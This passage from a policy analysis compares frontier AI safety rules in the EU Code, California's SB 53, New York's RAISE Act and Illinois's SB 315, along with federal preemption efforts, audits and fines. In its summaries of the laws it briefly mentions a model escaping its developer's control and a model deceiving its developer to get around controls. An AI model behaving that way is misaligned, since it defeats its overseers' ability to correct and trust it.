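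The Code still matters even if California leads, because neither jurisdiction is stricter on every subject. Under the theory, a company that wants one global policy will follow the stricter rule on each subject, so it would test its models to the EU's standard and publish its framework as California requires. This would be better for safety than either law alone. Improving the weaker parts of one text may therefore achieve more than trying to make the two identical.

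### How much the effect adds to the case for Brussels

The argument for a de facto Brussels effect is sound for duties that a developer must meet before anyone uses a model, mainly evaluating it and securing its weights. Because of the way companies build models, these duties would protect people outside Europe even if every other government ignored the Code. The argument is much weaker for release decisions, regional safeguards and access for testers. The stronger claim that Brussels would write the world's rules for frontier AI has little support so far, at least in the United States.

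Safety contributors could justify working on the Code without that stronger claim. In the earlier invented example comparing the three approaches, EU rules reached 70% of frontier development, and one more person working on them was worth 0.007. A complete Brussels effect would raise reach to 100% and the value to 0.01, an increase of less than half. If developers kept their most dangerous models out of Europe and reach fell to 35%, the value would drop to 0.0035, still almost eight times the figure for summit diplomacy. The case for working on EU rules therefore depends more on whether developers obey them than on whether the rules spread beyond Europe.

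## September 2025 to autumn 2026: three state laws and the federal attempts to override them

California's influence on other states began with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required more of developers than any state law passed since. CSIS notes that, besides setting rules on safety protocols, shutdown and outside audits, it would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to know which customers were training powerful models on them. Experts told CSIS that even Europeans who wanted strict AI rules would have found the bill excessive at the time.

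### What the sponsors of SB 53 gave up

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 does little to address this objection. It has the same compute threshold, and most of its duties apply only to companies with high revenue. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general propose adding smaller developers, but legislators dropped that provision. SB 53 changed the duties far more than the coverage, which suggests that companies' objections to SB 1047 had more influence than the reason Newsom gave.

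The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The group took no position on any bill and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". According to CSIS, it favoured transparency, testing by outside experts and protection for whistleblowers. In July, legislators added to SB 53 a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the bill reached the governor. The law therefore contains much of the transparency the group recommended but little of the verification.

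To pass SB 53, Senator Wiener and his allies also gave up SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its duties on computing clusters and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, its liability rules for developers. They kept the written safety plan, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but gave companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. Since SB 1047 had already failed, it is fairer to compare SB 53 with the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul, which covered neither incidents nor whistleblowers.

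### What SB 53 makes a developer do

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a company has used. In May 2026, CSIS found public estimates above the threshold for only three models, all from OpenAI and xAI, whereas METR names Google and Anthropic among the companies the law covers.

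The law concerns "catastrophic risk", the foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human involvement, or escaping its developer's control. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes an exception for information that people could get in much the same form from a public source.

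A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. It does not set the thresholds or specify which tests to run. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Under the EU Code, only the AI Office is sure to see such reasons. The state law lets developers black out trade secrets and security details if they keep the full text for five years.

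By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and explain what part outsiders played. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so the developer doesn't have to tell California about a stolen model if nobody is hurt. The EU Code requires a report of such a theft within five days. California's definition does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk.

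The whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage these risks. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. All other employees in California are also protected if they report a breach of SB 53. These protections matter because the state has few other ways to find out that a company has ignored its own framework. No official or auditor routinely checks even the quarterly summaries of internal risks that companies send to the state.

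### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain severe risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature then change it, through what New York calls chapter amendments. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from SB 53. Gluck finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents identically and that their framework requirements are nearly identical.

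The ban on dangerous releases was the greatest loss. No state law now forbids a developer to release a dangerous model, unless the developer has promised in its own framework not to. According to CSIS, the original bill also required outside audits, which met fierce opposition, and protected whistleblowers, but neither provision is in the final law. An earlier version covered developers based on how much they spent on computing power, and included some cheap models trained on the output of larger ones. The final law uses California's revenue threshold instead, so a start-up can raise and spend a great deal on training and still avoid most of the duties until it earns $500 million a year.

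Some of the changes made the law stricter. Legislators lowered the harm threshold from 100 deaths to 50 and added loss of control to the list of risks. They also removed wording that would have limited the law to harms that were a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. New York still requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened.

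The RAISE Act also created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with it, name their main owners and pay its running costs. The office can write detailed rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. This may become the most useful part of the New York law, because officials could respond to a new kind of risk without waiting for a new bill. That depends on whether they use the power, and they cannot enforce the law until 1 January 2027.

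### Illinois and the return of outside audits

Illinois passed the audit requirement that supporters had failed to secure in California and New York. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. The auditor must understand frontier safety and have no financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. The company must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but can insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on the company's premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

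METR explains that the auditors check whether a company wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports, but do not judge whether its models are safe. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. An audit would still catch a company that promised a particular test and never ran it. Without one, California could learn about the missing test only from an employee or the company itself.

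| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 |
| Scope of main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| Safety framework and report on each new model | Published | Published | Published and audited every year |
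| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with more places to report |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
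| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for registration | Emergency Management Agency for registration; civil penalties for other breaches |

Two other Californian bills dealt with who would do such checks. SB 813 proposed private bodies to certify AI systems, much as Fathom had suggested, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

The history of the audit requirement is encouraging for people who work on state bills. California removed it in 2025 and New York a few months later, but Illinois adopted it the following summer. A provision that fails in one state can succeed in another, and a company that operates nationally then has to comply. However, the Illinois bill passed after Anthropic's Mythos had made frontier risks much more prominent, so its supporters may have had an easier task than Wiener.

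### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first federal attempt to override state AI laws would have put nothing in their place. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed that states should lose federal money if they enforced AI laws during the next ten years, and Republicans added the proposal to the 2025 budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, through an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, writes that by September Cruz was insisting the idea was "not at all dead". Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against preemption.

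As he had predicted, it returned in November 2025, when Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, called for a ban on state AI laws in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed. In 2026 Republicans considered attaching preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Wiener called the campaign "a Night of the Living Dead" in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

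Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold certain funds in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with "onerous" AI laws. Republicans were divided. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can’t block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Butler likewise argued that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

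The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was still stalled in the spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws, using Colorado's AI Act as its example. EPIC replied that the Commission has no power to preempt state law.

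By then, Colorado had replaced that act with a weaker one. The original dealt with high-risk uses of AI, not frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the original, and that legislators rewrote it before any court ruled. The administration therefore saw a state weaken its law without having to prove its own legal theory, although the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

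Its clearest effect on frontier safety was in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced a bill that used California's two thresholds and required a public safety plan and incident reports within 15 days. It also gave whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one and plans to reintroduce the bill.

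Elsewhere the effect of federal pressure is harder to see. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 at the same point in 2025. The number of states that had passed one fell by a larger proportion, from 39 to 29. Legislators also turned towards child safety and data centres, two subjects that Trump's order had said the federal government should leave alone. But the states that passed no law were not clearly more Republican than the others, and the difference in broadband funding was modest. Federal pressure may have kept several states from passing AI laws, but New York kept its law and Illinois passed one.

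### March to July 2026: what Congress might offer in return

The White House could not override state AI laws itself, so on 20 March 2026 it asked Congress to do so. Its legislative framework, which has no legal force, proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise a developer for what others do illegally with its product. States could still protect children, prosecute fraud, decide where data centres go and choose their own AI tools, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). They would keep most of their ordinary powers but lose the one that frontier safety laws depend on, because testing a model and securing its weights are part of development.

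On 4 June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft that did offer something in exchange. It would suspend for three years state laws on how companies develop AI, while leaving states free to regulate how people use it. Federal law would require large frontier developers to publish a framework, report on each new model and submit to an audit every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former US AI Safety Institute, would oversee this with $300 million over three years. The federal duties, like the suspension, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

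On frontier safety alone, the federal bill was a serious offer. It would have protected whistleblowers, which New York's law does not, and required twice as many audits as Illinois does, starting before 2028. But developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), so New York and Illinois would have lost their 72-hour deadlines. States would also have been unable to respond to new dangers during the three-year freeze, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

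Business groups including the Business Software Alliance supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Trade unions and consumer groups attacked the preemption clause, and the Democrats who chair their party's House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They feared that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge state laws it was not meant to cover.

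Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills so each could go to the right committee. They introduced the part on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said that the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" too, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

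### After the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 changed each side's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took full control of six more state governments. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

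On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption". Federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but allowing stricter ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she also wants audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that have not passed expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so she will probably have to reintroduce hers.

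Democrats still cannot pass such a law alone. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any AI law must survive a presidential veto. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono sees this as an opening for a light federal law. His earlier comment on a frontier AI proposal by Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), argued that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state ones.

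Republicans face the same obstacle, because from January a bill that simply cancels the state laws will need Democratic votes to pass the House. Each party can therefore block the other's preferred law until at least the next election, and if neither gives way, the state laws stay. As of late November 2026, the executive order was still in force, but courts had not endorsed the theory behind it. The trade commission's statement was still a proposal, and no federal measure had overridden any of the three frontier laws.

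This stalemate gives safety contributors better odds than they could have counted on in 2025. The 99 to 1 vote against a ten-year ban with nothing in return was reassuring, but it didn't show how senators would vote on a milder version. Trump's order came only three months after SB 53 became law. Contributors had good reason then to fear that federal action would wipe out the states' work, though it hasn't so far.

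### Wasted effort or a template for Congress?

The state laws have already influenced what Congress is considering. The June draft uses California's $500 million revenue threshold, its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage, its reporting deadlines and its term "frontier AI framework". Lawyers at DLA Piper, whom Hendrix cites, thought the provisions drew on the three state laws. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) calls the draft a nationalisation of the states' approach. The general idea of a safety framework could have come from the Seoul commitments, but they do not contain those numbers.

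The template also has some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal law built on SB 53 would therefore be more likely to win Republican votes than one built on SB 1047, which is an argument for Wiener's concessions.

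This changes how much a contributor stands to lose from preemption. The earlier invented comparison assumed that preemption would leave nothing of the state laws, and work on EU rules overtook work on state laws once the chance of preemption passed 27%. If a federal law kept half of what the state laws achieve, the chance would have to pass 54%. If it kept three quarters, work on the state laws would stay slightly ahead even if preemption were certain. The people who worked on the state laws can claim credit for what is kept only if Congress would otherwise have written something weaker, but the copied numbers are evidence that their work had at least some influence.

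State laws may also help as a bargaining chip. Companies want one national rule and may concede more to get it as more states legislate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that its own economist expects from faster use of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what the three frontier laws would cost, but it does show how much the industry claims a single rule would be worth. At a discussion reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

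The federal offers improved as state laws accumulated. In July 2025, when no state had a frontier safety law in force, Republicans offered nothing in return for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. By June 2026, the draft offered audits twice a year in return for a three-year suspension. But Mythos had appeared by then, and CSIS reports that it worried the White House enough to consider government review of the most capable models before release. Trump's advisers settled for a voluntary scheme that June. Some members of Congress would probably have wanted federal safety rules by then even without the state laws.

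State laws are useful as a bargaining chip only if their supporters are willing to give them up. Trahan's new version would let states keep every stronger law, so companies would accept federal duties and still have to follow New York's deadlines. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, said on 1 December that the question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not", and a federal minimum does not guarantee one. Butler thinks that if Congress matched the strongest state protections, the federal law could become a common standard in practice. That would suit safety contributors well, but it gives industry, and a president who wants light regulation, little reason to agree. A deal would probably have to include some limit on future state laws.

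A federal override would also affect some state provisions much more than others. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so it will have had some effect even if Congress overrides it in 2027. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, and a three-year suspension passed in 2027 would delay them until 2030. If the audits required by the federal law itself were weak or late, contributors would have lost the only outside check in any of the three state laws before anyone had used it. Much therefore depends on details such as the start dates, who licenses the auditors and what happens when the federal law expires.

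How California carries out its law may influence those details. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. If officials in Sacramento can show which disclosures were useful and which ones companies left blank, people negotiating a federal bill will have evidence for keeping or tightening a requirement. Groups such as Encode and Secure AI Project, which helped write and pass the state laws, know the reasons for each clause and could advise on which ones to trade away. Work on the state laws is therefore easier to reuse in Washington than diplomatic contacts from the summits would have been in Sacramento.

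## The argument that fragmented rules do not bind frontier developers

By late 2026 a large frontier developer had to follow the EU's rules and California's, and was preparing for New York's and Illinois's. Critics say that such a patchwork does not bind the companies that matter most. They make four separate claims, often for opposite reasons:

- Many sets of rules raise costs without making AI safer. Trade associations and the White House say this.
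- Companies write the safety plans they have to follow, so they can also weaken them. This worries people who want stricter law, such as Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the Code and insists that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS.
- Fines are too small to matter. Even Kwame Raoul, the attorney general who will enforce the Illinois law, has said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.
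- No single jurisdiction can set the pace of a race that includes other countries. OpenAI used a version of this argument against state rules when it wrote to Governor Newsom, while some safety advocates use it to argue for a treaty.

These claims are hard to reconcile. If fines are too small to change what companies do, the rules are unlikely to make America lose its lead over China.

### Cost without safety

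Two weeks after SB 53 became law, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned that companies might face "a medley of compliance burdens". CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) compared SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, and listed five main differences. Governor Hochul signed the amended New York law on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the amendments removed two of these differences and narrowed a third:

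| Difference | October 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required before release | New York only | Neither state |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | New York 100, California more than 50 | More than 50 in both |
| Maximum fine | New York $10 million, then $30 million; California $1 million | New York $1 million, then $3 million; California $1 million |
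| Deadline for most incident reports | New York 72 hours, California 15 days | Unchanged |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | California only | Unchanged, but it puts no duty on developers |

The White House's objection is broader. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund it. But CSIS points out that the same plan calls for better evaluations of AI models and protection against theft and misuse, which are also aims of the state laws.

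The main reply to the complaint about cost is that the rules have converged, so a developer can do much of the compliance work once and reuse it in several places. CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a written safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce risks and some form of publication. CSIS attributes this partly to overlap among the people involved. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before he worked on the Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the report that led to SB 53. The same few companies also lobbied everywhere.

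Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, goes further and calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "a coherent compliance regime". In his account, California contributed transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois independent audits, all built on shared definitions. The legal texts support him on the definitions. "Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" each have the same meaning in all three texts: AGORA's archived copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the version that senators considered in May.

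Legislators also tried to limit duplication. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model with its system card, a technical document that many companies already publish at release. California and New York may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict. The Illinois amendment allowed a similar substitution if the federal rule also required independent audits. California's law overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

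Dunne's comparison with Europe is less useful. He argues that the federal draft of June 2026 was stricter than the AI Act because it required outside assessment, while the EU lets manufacturers declare their own compliance. But self-declaration comes from the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Developers who sign the Code must normally use outside testers for their frontier models. "Coherent" is also a strong word for three laws whose three sets of officials could read the same definition differently.

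Some real differences remain. California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, whereas New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe one has happened. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms the 72-hour deadline in Illinois, which CSIS incorrectly lists with California's deadline. California also lets a company choose a different schedule for its quarterly summaries of internal risk, while in New York the state must agree to the change.

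The gap between Europe and the states is wider. According to CSIS, about fifteen models fell between the EU's compute threshold and the higher American one in May 2026, so the heavier EU duties could apply to them but the state laws could not. The definitions of an incident differ too. If one person dies after following a model's dangerous instructions, the developer may have to report the death to the AI Office. None of the three states would count it as a critical safety incident unless someone had gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, the model had escaped control, or the death was part of a much larger catastrophe.

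Companies must spend money on lawyers and paperwork to handle these differences, but the burden is modest for companies with revenue above $500 million. None of the differences forces a developer to break one law to obey another, because a company that meets the earlier deadline or the wider definition also meets the later or narrower one.

The claim that the extra rules add no safety is less well supported. CCIA says that independent audits would create costs "without increasing safety", but gives no evidence, and the Illinois audits should at least expose broken promises. CSIS objects more persuasively that Illinois also puts duties on the auditors, and that the risk of penalties may drive away independent researchers, who are already scarce. If so, a badly designed audit rule could reduce outside checking.

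The states agreed quickly partly because they settled on what leading companies already did. CSIS calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator" and finds that state bills have moved away from duties to act safely and towards duties to disclose. Companies can follow such rules in several places at little cost, but the drawback is that they still decide what to promise.

### Plans that companies can rewrite

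SB 53 holds a large developer to its own safety framework but sets no minimum for most of the subjects the framework must cover. For example, a framework might say that the company will stop training a model if it becomes dangerous before security is ready. California can fine the company for breaking that promise, but the company can avoid the fine by deleting the promise first and publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. No official approves the change or judges the justification. The company can also act on the revised framework before the public sees it. New York's law has the same rule, as did the Illinois amendment.

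Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that had helped set the pattern for the industry, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge, its firmest limit on its plans, in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version did offer more information about the company's plans, though, through safety roadmaps and risk reports.

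SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks. California could not have made Anthropic keep its pledge. If the policy was part of Anthropic's legal framework, the company could lawfully change it by publishing the new text with its reasons. If the policy was a separate voluntary document, the law's rule on changes did not apply to it.

There are good reasons to let companies revise their plans. Tests go out of date, and a framework written for one generation of models may be useless for the next. If companies could never withdraw a promise, they would make fewer and vaguer ones, and the developer with the most demanding framework would take the greatest legal risk. But these reasons do not justify the lack of a legal minimum that every plan must meet.

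The state laws still restrict companies in a few ways. A large developer must follow its current framework, must announce any material change to it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The unannounced changes that Zhu found in many voluntary frameworks would break the law if they were material. A company that weakens its plans must therefore do so in public, where employees, journalists and legislators can object. If a rule binds when companies change their conduct to avoid a penalty, SB 53 probably binds them on disclosure but hardly at all on how much risk they accept.

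The Code gives companies less discretion. A signatory can revise its framework if it gives the AI Office a changelog and its reasons, but it cannot revise the Code itself. It must still assess the four listed risks, normally use outside testers, and stop if it judges a risk unacceptable. The provisions described earlier make no allowance for a competitor's lead, so a signatory could not justify going ahead by relying on a clause like Anthropic's alone. It could change its own definition of an acceptable risk. The AI Office would then have to show that the new definition was inadequate, which may be difficult because governments have never agreed on a definition.

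Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials can also start a "structured dialogue" with a provider about a risk. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding by formal decision, so the provider can no longer drop it by editing a policy document. None of the three states has given its officials a comparable power.

CSIS gives the example of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The decision was in line with the company's Seoul pledge, but no authority could have compelled it, and another developer might have decided differently. That was true in April 2026, but since 2 August the Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, so the criticism now applies more to the American states than to Europe.

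### How large the fines are

The AI Act and the state laws set very different maximum fines. European Commission's *Article 101* gives the EU ceiling as 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act set theirs in dollars, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the figures for SB 315. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion in every year, they come to:

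| Law | Maximum fine | In dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% |
| SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% |

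Such a company earns $1 million about every 13 minutes. To match the largest EU fine, California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each. It is unclear what counts as one violation. An attorney general could argue for counting each broken promise or each model separately, but that is unlikely to produce 1,200 violations.

New York's original penalty ceilings would have made little difference. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut both ceilings by 90%, but even the old maximum of $30 million is only 0.075% of $40 billion. The bill's supporters therefore lost less from this cut than from the removal of the ban on dangerous releases.

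SB 53 and the RAISE Act also have a gap for smaller companies. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the fines for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model, fail to report an incident, and face no such fine.

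The EU ceiling is based on the preceding year's turnover, so it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. If the developer had earned $20 billion the year before it earned $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 1.5% of its current revenue. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that a provider acted intentionally or negligently, keep the fine proportionate and take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

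An example with invented figures shows why the difference matters. A developer can save $10 million by skipping tests it promised in its framework. In California, it would still gain $9 million even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum for one violation. In the EU, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost it $12 million on average, so it would do better to run the tests. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to be above about 8% to make skipping the tests a loss. European fines can therefore deter companies, but only if companies believe the Commission will impose them.

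### What else a company could lose

In Europe, a company could lose more by having to withdraw a model than by paying a fine. If the developer in the example earned a fifth of its $40 billion revenue in the EU, two months without those sales would cost it about $1.3 billion, more than the largest fine. Before asking for a withdrawal, the AI Office can examine the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The legal text lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and a company that refuses faces a fine under the same 3% ceiling. A determined developer might pay the fine, but it would be defying the authority that supervises all its models in Europe.

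The states have weaker tools. SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework, although attorneys general can sometimes get court orders under more general laws. Whistleblowers have stronger remedies. A California court can quickly order a company to stop retaliating against an employee. Once the employee has shown that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove, to a high standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. From 2027, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has registered with the state's oversight office and paid its share of the costs. This gives the state some control over who operates there, but a company can register without showing that its model is safe.

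If a model caused a disaster, claims for damages could be far larger than any state fine. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave existing liability law in place. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue and lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible. A published framework could still help victims in court, because if the developer had called a test necessary and then skipped it, lawyers could use its own words as evidence of negligence. The risk of such a lawsuit might make a developer more careful, but it might also make its lawyers prefer a framework with fewer promises.

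Concern for reputation has not been enough to make companies keep their voluntary pledges, as the Seoul commitments showed. An official finding that a company broke the law might matter more than criticism from a nonprofit, particularly to banks, hospitals and governments that buy its products. Publicly traded companies in the United States must also disclose significant legal risks, and shareholders can sue if a company misled them. A $1 million fine alone would not worry investors much, but proof that executives had misdescribed their safety practices could.

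These consequences make the small size of the state fines less of a problem than the percentages suggest, but most of the consequences depend on somebody discovering the breach. California has no routine audit, so a company may reasonably expect a breach to go undiscovered. Better detection would probably improve compliance with SB 53 more than a fine ten times as large.

### A race that includes other countries

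Regional rules cannot cover everyone who might build a dangerous model. Under European Commission guidance, the EU's duties apply when a model is placed on the European market, and New York's law also requires some link to the state. Neither applies to a Chinese company that trains a model in China and sells it only there.

The rules largely do not cover governments either. California and New York exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the race became a contest between armed forces, these laws would do very little to constrain it. They also do not limit how fast a company may train its next model or how much computing power it may use, so developers and their investors would still set the pace even under full compliance.

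The reply is that most frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based in California and sell in Europe. Stan confirms that the EU's enforcement powers cover OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies also compete directly with one another, so a rule that applies to all of them removes much of the reason to fear that a careful company will lose customers to a careless one, even without the Chinese government's cooperation.

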